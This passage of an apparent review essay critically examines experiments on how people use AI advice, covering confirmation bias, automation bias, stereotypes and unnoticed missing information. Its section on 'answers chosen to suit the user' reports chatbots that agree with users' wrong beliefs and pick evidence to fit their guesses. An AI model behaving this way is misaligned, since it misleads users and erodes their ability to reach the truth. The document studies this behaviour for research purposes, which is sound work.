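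This argument doesn't hold for people who switch diagnoses. The researchers asked how confident participants were in their final diagnosis, which for these people wasn't the one they had rated first. Suppose a user gives her first choice a 50 per cent chance and the other two 25 per cent each. She believes the AI names the right diagnosis 70 per cent of the time and each of the wrong ones 15 per cent. If it agrees with her, she should become 82 per cent confident. If it names one of the alternatives, she should switch to it and be 61 per cent confident. An unbiased user's confidence would therefore rise by 32 points after agreement and 11 after contradiction.

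The participants who switched behaved much like this user. They were 0.24 points more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

Participants who kept their first diagnosis despite the contradiction provide better evidence of bias. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than the 0.96 points that people gained after a confirmation. Consider a user with the same view of the AI who is 80 per cent sure of her diagnosis and gives each of two alternatives 10 per cent. She should keep her diagnosis after a contradiction, but her confidence should fall to 59 per cent, a larger change than the rise to 95 per cent that should follow agreement. The participants showed the opposite pattern, as people with confirmation bias would.

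However, these participants may have kept their diagnosis because they thought the AI was poor, and if so, its disagreement should have worried them little. The study did not measure each person's trust in the AI in a way that could rule this out. Asking all participants how likely their first diagnosis still was, even if they had abandoned it, would have allowed a fairer test, because the average estimate should not change if users are unbiased.

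The longer decision times after a contradiction are also weak evidence, since choosing between two answers takes longer than considering one. The study cannot show whether any of the changes were improvements, because the researchers, who are not doctors, wrote the cases from a public dataset of artificial records and did not score any diagnosis as correct. Participants also judged invented patients, and people with symptoms of their own might be more reluctant to give up a diagnosis that they hope for or fear.

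### When both are wrong

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, had the right answers. He asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, using data from earlier medical studies. Each physician made a diagnosis alone, could revise it after seeing the AI's advice, and could revise it again after seeing advice with an explanation. They made 330 diagnoses in total and described their reasoning aloud as they went. Rosenbacke classified the errors by who was wrong at the start:

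| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | No error if she keeps her diagnosis | False conflict if she switches |
| Physician wrong at first | True conflict if she does not switch | False confirmation |

The AI's advice slightly improved the physicians' accuracy overall, but it also led some of them to abandon correct diagnoses. False confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of all errors. In these cases, the physicians appeared to trust the AI blindly and did not look for more information. When they rejected correct advice, they often seemed to be sticking to their first decision, which Rosenbacke calls commitment bias.

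Even a share of false confirmations as large as two-thirds does not by itself show that physicians favour agreement. In the earlier example of overlapping errors, the user is right 70 per cent of the time and the system 80. They disagree in 20 of 100 cases, and the user is right in only 5 of those, so her best policy is to follow the system whenever they disagree. She will then make 20 errors, and 15 of them, or 75 per cent, will be false confirmations. If the errors of the user and the system were independent, the same policy would also produce 20 errors, but only 6 would be false confirmations. The share therefore depends heavily on how often the person and the system are wrong on the same cases.

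A physician who receives a false confirmation was already wrong before the AI gave any advice, so the advice harmed the patient only if the physician would otherwise have caught the mistake, perhaps by examining the child again. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need a comparison group that reconsiders the same cases without advice. Rosenbacke's interviews with 11 physicians suggest that agreement can end the search for evidence, but they can't show how often it does. Rosbach and colleagues measured more directly what happens when an AI repeats a person's mistake, in pathology experiments discussed below with the evidence on time limits.

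Rosenbacke recommends deciding whether further checks are needed based on the risk to the patient and the accuracy of the AI, and this advice still holds despite these objections. Other writers had proposed using AI as a second medical opinion, with no further action needed when it agrees with the physician. In the example of overlapping errors, 15 of the 80 answers on which the user and the system agree are wrong, so that policy would miss many mistakes even if every physician were unbiased.

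He and his colleagues also reanalysed a study of 109 clinicians who used an AI system to diagnose melanoma, covering 4,512 diagnoses. With the AI's help, new false conflicts cancelled out most of the improvement from corrected mistakes, especially among the most experienced clinicians. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts mainly accept what they already believe. Bashkirova and Krpan found more scepticism among people who claimed expertise, whereas the more experienced clinicians in this study seem to have been easier to mislead.

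Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), who had worked on the melanoma study, write in a published reply that its purpose was to build an AI system that could explain its diagnoses, and to measure how the system affected clinicians' accuracy, confidence and trust. The clinicians diagnosed the same lesions at different times. Doctors who look at the same image twice sometimes change their minds without any advice, so some of the apparent false conflicts may be ordinary inconsistency.

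### Radiologists compared with a Bayesian benchmark

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) estimated how much an AI system's advice should have changed each judgement. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and gave the probability of various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

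The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could use extra information when it came in a familiar form.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with those of a Bayesian reader who had the same information. They worked in log odds, which turn Bayes' rule into addition. A Bayesian reader adds the evidence from the AI's prediction to the log odds from her own reading, after removing whatever the AI's evidence has in common with hers. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image.

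These mistakes partly cancel out when the reader and the AI agree, but reinforce each other when they disagree. Suppose, in the example of overlapping errors, that the user is 70 per cent sure of her first answer, assumes independence and gives the system's evidence half its proper weight:

| | Her confidence in her first answer | How often that answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| System agrees | 82 per cent | 81 per cent |
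| System disagrees | 54 per cent | 25 per cent |

Her confidence is almost exactly right when the system agrees, though only by luck, but when it disagrees she keeps an answer that is wrong three times out of four. The weight of one half is only illustrative, but the example shows how a user could handle agreement well and still get no benefit from a system more accurate than she is.

This is better evidence of a problem than any acceptance rate, because it shows that professionals underuse advice that would have helped them. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a preprint based on an experiment with radiologists and novices, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. But giving the AI's evidence too little weight isn't necessarily confirmation bias. A radiologist who halves the weight of every prediction, whether it supports or contradicts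 her judgment, isn't favoring the predictions that agree with her.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kappes and colleagues that found a bias towards agreement in how people use advice from others. Participants could adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised their bets more than disagreement lowered them, and they took account of how strongly the partner held an opinion only when it agreed with theirs. The second result is harder to attribute to a generally low opinion of partners, because a participant with that opinion should still respond more to a confident objection than to a hesitant one. Researchers could run the same test with software by varying the displayed probability.

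After this correction, the experiments support a narrower claim than their titles often suggest. People often underuse advice that contradicts them, and at least some physicians stop looking for evidence when a system agrees with them. Good experimental evidence shows that people weigh agreement and disagreement unequally when the advice comes from a person, but the evidence that they do so with software is suggestive at best.

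### Selective adherence and stereotypes

In the experiments described so far, the prior belief was a judgement about one case, but it can also be a stereotype about a group. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for selective adherence to advice that fits such a stereotype, using three experiments in the Netherlands with the same imaginary task.

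Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The lowest score was always a 4, and it never belonged to the teacher with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95 per cent accurate.

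The first experiment, with 605 members of the public, tested for automation bias. Only 11.5 per cent of participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, compared with 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. Most dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. The second experiment, with 904 people, again found no significant difference between the two sources.

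These results show that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to human experts. They do not show that participants were right to override the score, because the task had no correct answer. A participant who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy could reasonably have followed the score, so the majority may have given it too little weight in this task.

To test selective adherence, the second experiment also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Half of the participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and the rest saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 per cent dismissed her when she had a Dutch name and 12.3 per cent when she had a Moroccan one. The odds ratio was 1.50 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40). The result was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04),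 which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc justify by having registered the direction of the effect in advance.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and got the opposite result. Of the 1,203 who were of Dutch descent, 8.3 per cent dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Dutch name, but only 5.0 per cent did so when she had a Moroccan one (odds ratio 0.57, p = 0.02). Civil servants were also less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm, at 4.8 per cent against 8.6 per cent for consultants. The table shows the percentage of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

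| Participants | Source of score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Algorithm | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Public | Consultants | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7 | 7.1 |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mainly attribute the reversal to a scandal. The Dutch tax authority had selected childcare-benefit claims for checking with a learning algorithm that took nationality into account, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of them of foreign descent, of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the survey of civil servants began. A third of the participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. The researchers think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, though perhaps only for a while.

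They also consider two other explanations. Civil servants might be less prejudiced because of their training, but other research has found discrimination among professionals too. The civil servants might also have given the answers they thought looked best, which is plausible because the invitation came from a panel linked to the government.

One result supports the explanation that the scandal made the civil servants distrust algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the source of the score made no significant difference. But this result does little to explain why the civil servants favoured the teacher with the Moroccan name, which they did whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The researchers had no survey of civil servants from before the scandal, so they could not separate its effect from differences between civil servants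 and the public.

The positive result among the public came almost entirely from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. When participants thought an algorithm had produced it, the Moroccan name raised dismissals by only one percentage point. The effect did not differ significantly between the two sources, so selective adherence might be equally strong for both, but the experiment provides little direct evidence of it for algorithms.

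The design also can't distinguish selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. Only the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan name. Participants who were prejudiced against her and ignored the scores would have dismissed her more often, and this would have counted as following the advice. Giving the Moroccan name to a teacher with a high score, or leaving the scores out for some participants, would have separated the two.

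Green and Chen's 2019 experiments, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, did include a comparison without advice. Members of the public read about people who had been arrested and predicted whether they would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk score. A score influenced participants more when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. This is better evidence that stereotypes affect the use of algorithmic advice, because the comparison accounts for how participants judged similar defendants without a score. But no group received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiments cannot show whether an algorithm makes the problem worse.

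## Experiments on how users interpret explanations and search for evidence

Many systems explain their recommendations, and users of chatbots can ask for further explanation. Suppose the program aboard the warship labels an aircraft "probable hostile" and shows that its speed and heading count towards the label while its altitude counts against it. The operator may show assimilation bias by deciding that the pilot chose that altitude to look harmless. If she can question the program, she may ask which attackers fly at this speed but not which airliners do, and her own search will then give her one-sided evidence. A program built on a chatbot may also tailor its answer to the suspicion in her question.

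In all three cases she becomes more confident that the aircraft is hostile, so her confidence alone is not enough to identify the cause. The cause matters because a clearer explanation will not help an operator who asks one-sided questions, and careful reading will not correct for evidence that the program selected to suit her.

### Explanations and the user's mental model

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 clinicians whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET recommended one or the other on the basis of a severity score from 0 to 3. For the first five patients, the clinicians saw only the recommendation and the score. For the other five, they also saw an explanation, which consisted of a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes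 and a bar chart of what had pushed this patient's score up or down. The median times per decision were:

| | Decided as the tool recommended | Decided against the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

The gap between the columns was statistically significant only when clinicians saw explanations. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that an explanation reassures clinicians who already agree with the tool, and that people use explanations to justify decisions they have already made.

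The times fit that account but can't establish it, because the researchers did not record what the clinicians thought before they saw the recommendation. The explanation may simply have persuaded some of those who agreed. The explanations also always came second, when the clinicians had more practice and perhaps less patience. Nine spent less than six minutes on all ten patients. Eight of the 23 clinicians reacted in the opposite way to the one suggested, finding the tool less reassuring with explanations, and only five found it more reassuring.

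The researchers ensured that the tool would wrongly recommend discharge for two patients. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, and these patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment. Of the 23 clinicians, 15 followed the wrong advice for the patient presented with only a score, and 11 followed it for the patient presented with a score and an explanation. These were commission errors, since the case notes contained the evidence that the tool did not use. Judging by the reported rates, these two patients account for nearly half of all decisions against the tool, so the longer times may partly reflect the extra thought that such cases need.

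Wysocki and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and ranged from nurses to consultants, which limits their conclusions. With 23 people, an observed rate of 65 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 45 to 81 per cent. The drop from 15 to 11 could be due to chance or to a difference between the two patients, so it is not good evidence that explanations protect against wrong advice.

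*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), an older project that first appeared as a working paper in 2021, provides stronger evidence on how explanations change beliefs. In one experiment, 607 laypeople played investment games, and in another, 153 property professionals estimated the listing prices of real German flats. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI system's predictions, and some also saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction, such as how much a balcony added to the price. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction.

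The explanations changed how people weighted the information in front of them and what they believed about it afterwards. People strengthened beliefs that the explanations supported but tended not to give up beliefs that the explanations contradicted, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate.

Suppose that half of a system's explanations attribute €30,000 of a flat's price to its balcony and half attribute €10,000, for an average of €20,000. An estate agent who starts by believing that the balcony adds €25,000, moves a fifth of the way towards each higher figure and ignores each lower one will end up close to €30,000. Her belief will then be further from the average than when she started, even though the explanations were balanced.

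Bauer and colleagues also found that people carried what they had learned into related decisions. In their hypothetical example, a loan officer discovers that a system assesses applicants by how they charge their phones, then judges his daughter's new boyfriend the same way.

Their theory distinguishes "maintenance" of a mental model, in which people select or perceive new information so that it fits, from "building", in which they restructure the model to fit new information. Maintenance includes assimilation, but a lopsided change in beliefs doesn't show that people reinterpreted the explanations. They may have understood the contrary explanations and distrusted them, or paid them little attention. It may even be reasonable for an experienced agent to distrust an explanation that subtracts money for a balcony, because it describes how the system calculates prices, not how the market sets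 them.

Researchers could isolate reinterpretation by asking users what each explanation means before asking whether they believe it, but the first answer may be unreliable. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied non-technical users who read similar explanations, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 as online workers. Participants felt they understood the system less well once the researchers examined that understanding.

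First impressions can also bias a user's mental model of a system. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) compared users who saw a system's strengths first with those who saw its weaknesses first. Users who saw the weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made significantly fewer errors, but they underestimated what the system could do. Those who saw its strengths first tended to rely on it too much.

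Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, so two people who have seen the same successes and failures in different orders should end up with the same opinion of a system. If their opinions differ, the first impression has probably affected how they read or weighted later evidence, as in Rabin and Schrag's model. Mistakes a user makes partway through the sequence are weaker evidence of bias. A user who has seen only successes has good reason to trust the system and will not expect its first failure, even if she is unbiased.

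Later experiments on explanations have had mixed results. Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on police officers' trust, and a 2025 study of gender bias found an effect on decisions in only one of its two tasks.

### Systems that share the user's bias

*It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people think a system is fairer when its gender bias resembles their own. Laypeople decided whether ten people were eligible for credit or, in a separate experiment, predicted whether ten convicts would reoffend. They made each decision alone, saw an AI recommendation and then decided again. In the credit task, one version of the AI accepted 40 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, while the other accepted 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. Both versions were right 80 per cent of the time. After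 exclusions, the analysis covered 134 people in the credit task and 132 in the reoffending task.

The researchers compared each participant's first decisions with the AI's recommendations, using both the separate acceptance rates for men and women and the gap between those rates. In both tasks, participants whose acceptance rates were closer to the AI's rated it as fairer and overrode it less. Similarity in the gender gap raised fairness ratings only in the reoffending task and had no significant effect on overriding in either task.

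The result on overriding is therefore weaker evidence about gender bias than it seems. A participant who accepts 80 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women has no gender gap, and neither does an AI that accepts 40 per cent of each. Yet she will override the AI on at least four people in ten, even if she never reads its advice, because she accepts twice as many people as it does.

The fairness ratings are harder to explain in this way, since a generous person could still call a strict system fair. However, the researchers randomly assigned the AI's bias but not the participants' own, so people whose acceptance rates differed from the AI's may have differed in other ways too. The measure was also coarse, because each participant judged only five men and five women, so one decision could change an acceptance rate by 20 percentage points.

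Even allowing for these objections, equalising a system's recommendations may not equalise decisions if users keep to their own first judgements. In both tasks, the further a participant's gender gap was from the AI's, the further the gap in their final decisions was from it too. Telling participants which features most influenced the AI's recommendations did not significantly change how fair they thought the AI was. It led them to override it more often in the credit task but not in the other.

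### Questions that contain the answer

Users of a search engine or chatbot can introduce a bias before they see any evidence. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people often choose search terms that reflect what they already suspect. Someone worried about coffee might search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", which would also return the benefits. People neither recognise that such queries are biased nor correct for the bias. Because the search engine returns what they asked for, they can read every page fairly and still end up with a one-sided picture.

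Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making*, gave 12 students ten loan applications from a real dataset. The students decided on each application alone, discussed it with ChatGPT for as long as they liked, decided again and then learned the right answer. Seven said they trusted ChatGPT more when its opinion or reasoning resembled their own.

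The students were right 54.2 per cent of the time alone and 53.3 per cent with ChatGPT, whose own proposals were right 49.2 per cent of the time. Half of the applications should have been accepted, so random guessing would have done about as well. Kamada and colleagues deliberately chose a model that was not consistently accurate on the task, but this left little chance of detecting harm from confirmation bias, because a student who ignored good reasons and one who weighed them carefully would have had similar scores.

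The chat logs are more informative because they record what the students chose to ask. Students asked for background, such as typical American salaries or the value of a loan in yen, in only 14.1 per cent of their messages. They asked for criteria in 28.2 per cent, for an opinion on the loan in 31.3 per cent, and for ChatGPT to make the whole decision in 26.4 per cent. Three students did better with ChatGPT than either they or ChatGPT did alone, and all three asked for background more often than average. Kamada and colleagues suggest that consulting a chatbot early, to understand the problem, may reduce confirmation bias.

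The suggestion to ask background questions first is sensible, but three successful students are poor evidence for it. If all 12 students had guessed, and had settled each disagreement with ChatGPT by tossing a coin, each would have had about a one in seven chance of beating both their own initial score and ChatGPT's. The chance of three or more doing so would have been over one in five. Students who ask for background may also be more careful in general. To test the idea, researchers would need to randomly assign some users to ask background questions first.

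Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, tested the effect of guidance on how to prompt an AI. They measured bias both in how people handled individual snippets of information and in their overall beliefs, since someone can judge each snippet fairly and still draw a biased conclusion from all of them. In their preliminary results, bias in overall beliefs persisted strongly, and neither using the AI nor the guidance changed it significantly. The AI was better than the human groups at identifying credible information, so it might have improved people's judgement. But a null result from research in progress can't rule out a modest benefit from the AI or the guidance.

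Li, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Improving Quality or Catering to Users*, found that chatbot answers matching people's expectations raised trust when information quality was low but reduced it when quality was high. A simple preference for agreement doesn't explain this result, because it should have raised trust in both conditions.

A user's questions affect what a chatbot says next, so researchers can't use chat logs alone to distinguish biased searching by the user from tailoring by the chatbot. An experiment could isolate search by fixing every answer in advance and recording which ones people open.

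### Answers chosen to suit the user

Chatbots tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In tests of seven families of language models by Wang and colleagues (2025), adding a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with wrong answers 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. The tests involved no human users, so they show that models adapt their answers but not how this affects what people believe.

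Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that tailored evidence can mislead even an unbiased user. In a simple case, a user tries to discover a rule about three numbers, as in Wason's task. She thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any three even numbers" equally likely, and one in a hundred even triples rises by two. A chatbot shows her 8, 10, 12. If it picks at random from the triples that fit the true rule, this example is a hundred times as likely under the narrower rule, and she should become 99 per cent sure of that rule. If the chatbot picks triples to fit her latest guess, she would see an example like this under either rule, and should stay at 50 per cent. An unbiased user who mistakes tailored examples for random ones will therefore become 99 per cent sure of the narrower rule when she should have stayed at 50.

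Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version. Suppose users hold each hypothesis in proportion to the evidence so far, and each user sees examples generated from the hypothesis she states. On average, the share of users who favour each hypothesis stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth, even though each user becomes more certain. If the examples came from the true rule instead, users who had that rule among their hypotheses would eventually settle on it.

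In their experiment, 557 online participants tried to discover the rule "all three numbers must be even", starting from 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and between rounds a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them a new triple that was supposed to fit the rule. The researchers varied how it chose the triples:

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
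|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even triples | 29.5 per cent | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1 per cent | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4 per cent | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9 per cent | +5.4 points |

Participants did not choose the triples, and each triple either fits a guess or doesn't, which leaves little room for interpretation. The differences between groups must therefore come mainly from the chatbot's choice of evidence. This experiment isolates the effect of tailoring more clearly than any other in this section.

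The chatbot without instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The difference between the uninstructed chatbot and the random triples was large and clearly significant, though the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. Participants shown contradictory triples did not find the rule significantly more often than those shown confirming ones.

Contradicting examples may have helped less than random ones because they can rule out too few rules. In the study's example, the chatbot answers the guess "increases by two" with 2, 8, 14. This refutes the guess, but the numbers still rise in equal steps, so the participant can move to another rule that is too specific. A random triple such as 14, 2, 30 would eliminate many such rules at once.

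The researchers told a fifth group's chatbot to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but gave it no instructions on choosing triples. In this group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, about twice the rate with the uninstructed chatbot. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to explain the low rates, and a chatbot with a neutral tone could do as much harm if it selected its evidence in the same way.

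The confidence figures need the same caution as those of Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, because participants rated their current guess, which might not be the one they started with. Dropouts are another concern, since about 16 per cent of the group that saw random triples gave no final confidence rating, compared with about 2 per cent of those who saw confirming ones. But even if 16 per cent were also missing from the count of who found the rule, and all of them had failed, the share who found it with random triples would still be about 25 per cent.

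Number puzzles have low stakes, and Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for political and social beliefs. They cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. People also rated the sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again, so asking users which system they prefer is a poor way to find one that corrects their mistakes.

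## Experiments on missing information

A chatbot that tailors its answers selects the evidence a user sees, but evidence can also go missing without deliberate selection, through three separate gaps. In a missed alert, the system has the relevant data but does not flag something it should have. In a missing input, the system never receives a relevant fact, though the person may know it. In an unnoticed gap, the person does not realise that the display is incomplete.

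| Gap | In the aircraft case | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alert | The program receives a civil transponder code but does not flag it | Read the code herself |
| Missing input | The program cannot process the radio call that she has just heard | Combine the call with the program's output |
| Unnoticed gap | The list of civil flights leaves out the day's delays | Think of something that nothing on the screen suggests |

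Only the unnoticed gap counts as omitted-evidence bias. An operator who ignores a visible transponder code relies too much on the program, and one who gives the radio call too little weight combines her evidence badly. The gaps can also coincide, for example if she assumes that the program also received the call.

### Judging from an incomplete list

The basic experiments on unnoticed gaps do not involve algorithms. To estimate how likely a complex system is to break down, engineers use fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree for a car that fails to start and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a final branch for all other problems. People who saw it put 7.8 per cent of failures in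 the final branch.

Other participants saw a pruned tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. People who saw the full tree had assigned 39 per cent of failures to those three branches, so the final branch should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose to only 14 per cent. Participants assigned the other 33 percentage points to the causes they could still see. Experienced car mechanics also assigned too little to the final branch, so ignorance of cars does not fully explain the error.

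One objection is that participants may have treated the omission as evidence. Someone who trusts the person who drew the tree might reasonably assume that it lists the main causes, and so that anything left out is rare. The same reasoning applies to software. If a program ranks "attacker" and "patrol aircraft" but doesn't list airliners, the operator can treat this as evidence against an airliner, but only if airliners are among the possibilities the program evaluates. Researchers could test this explanation by letting participants watch a coin toss decide which branches to remove. The omission would then carry no information, so any remaining shortfall would be due to neglect.

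*Fault Trees* also reports that a cause seemed more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Similarly, a program that lists "fighter" and "bomber" separately could make an attack seem more probable than a program that lists only "attacker", even with the same evidence.

The psychologists David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and their colleagues studied the same tendency in people judging products and called it "omission neglect". In one of their basic designs, some people evaluate a product from a short description and others from a long one. People who see only one description tend to form about equally strong opinions whether it is short or long. People who see descriptions of different lengths together notice that the short one leaves things out and judge more cautiously.

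An unbiased judge should take account of a description's length even without another description to compare it with. Suppose a camera is equally likely to be good or bad, and each favourable fact is independent of the others and 1.5 times as likely if the camera is good. Three such facts should make a buyer 77 per cent sure that it is good, and eight should make her 96 per cent sure. A buyer who is equally confident in both cases has ignored the five missing facts. Decision-support systems often show one case at a time, so users may lack the comparison that would reveal missing information.

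In these product studies, people know little about why some facts are missing. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), by the economist Benjamin Enke, participants had the information they needed to correct for what they didn't see. They estimated an average from a sample of numbers. Numbers that supported their first guess appeared on the screen, while others stayed hidden.

Suppose a computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and a participant has guessed that their average is above 100. She sees 110, 130, 130 and 150, and knows the two hidden numbers are below 100. The visible numbers average 130, but the hidden ones should average about 70, so her best estimate of the average of all six is (520 + 140)/6, or 110.

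Enke found that a substantial share of participants just averaged the numbers they saw. Further versions of the experiment suggested that many of them did not think of the hidden numbers, and that this happened more often when the problem required more complex calculations. Enke's participants could have avoided the error, unlike those in Batista and Griffiths's experiment, who didn't know that the chatbot was tailoring its examples.

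Failing to notice missing information can also look like confirmation bias, because people who see only supporting numbers will become more confident even if they didn't search selectively or distrust anything.

### When the system stays silent

A missed alert is different because the evidence may still be visible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do, while the other half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the instruments were always right.

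Students who had the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though it contradicted both their training and the instruments.

Nothing was missing from the display, so the students seem to have relied on the computer to alert them instead of checking the instruments. Checking was clearly feasible, since the unaided students did the same task with almost no misses. Still, it is reasonable to check somewhat less when a reliable system gives no alert.

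Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. Results from students on a simple simulator are weak evidence about airline pilots, who have far more practice at monitoring instruments and much more to lose. However, the 2010 review of automation bias found it in experts as well as novices, so experience may not be enough to prevent it.

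A NASA-funded report, *Automation*, compares performance on identical events with and without an aid, and argues that omission errors arise from the aid itself, not from a general tendency towards complacency. It also finds that the aid modestly improved performance on events it handled correctly. Whether people are better off with an aid therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose an aid raises the detection rate by 5 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 38 when it misses an event, as in the simulator experiment. The gain outweighs the loss only if the aid misses fewer than about 12 per cent of events, since 5/(5 + 38) is 0.116. The threshold would be lower still if the calculation included wrong recommendations and the harm from false alarms.

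Medical images are a more complicated case because the reader has to interpret the evidence as well as look at it. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues showed 20 film readers mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and asked which women they would recall after screening. The readers also saw marks from a program that highlights suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the program's output was wrong for half of the cancers. In a second study, 19 other readers judged the same cases without the program.

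The readers who had the program detected a significantly smaller share of the cancers. The difference was greatest for cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. A reader who half-notices a faint shadow may decide it is harmless because the program didn't mark it. The missing mark would then have affected how she interpreted the evidence, not just how she searched for it. If she had already overlooked the cancer, the missing mark would falsely confirm her belief that there was none.

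Alberdi and colleagues ran the second study to explain the surprising results of the first, so readers were not randomly assigned to work with or without the program, and the two groups may have differed in skill or in their willingness to recall women. The program also failed far more often in this set than it would in a normal clinic. The results suggest that unmarked cancers are a danger, but they can't show that the program does more harm than good in ordinary screening.

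### When the person knows what the system does not

When an algorithm lacks an input, a person can improve on it by adding the missing information. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people tend to do this badly through "naïve advice-weighting", in which they average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't.

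Suppose that a shop manager predicts demand for a product with help from an algorithm that is right about everything in its data. She is less good at interpreting those data, and tends to predict 10 units too many. Usually she knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't, but today she has learned that a competitor is closing, which will add 40 units. In both cases, she splits the difference between the two predictions:

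| | Algorithm | Manager alone | Halfway between | True demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private information | 100 | 110 | 105 | 100 |
| Competitor closing | 100 | 150 | 125 | 140 |

On an ordinary day, she should follow the algorithm completely, which is a weight of advice of 1. On the day the competitor closes, the right weight is only 0.2, because her own prediction is much closer to the truth than the algorithm's. A constant weight of 0.5 is too low on the first day and too high on the second.

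More generally, let *e* be her error in interpreting the shared data, *p* the true effect of her private information, and *w* the weight she gives the algorithm. The error in her final prediction is (1 − *w*)*e* − *wp*. The second term grows in proportion to *p*, so with a fixed weight she loses the most when her private information matters most. No choice of *w* removes her error while keeping all her private information. Ignoring the algorithm keeps both, and following it completely removes both.

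She would do better to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for the effect of her private information. This correctly gives 100 on the ordinary day and 100 + 40 when the competitor closes.

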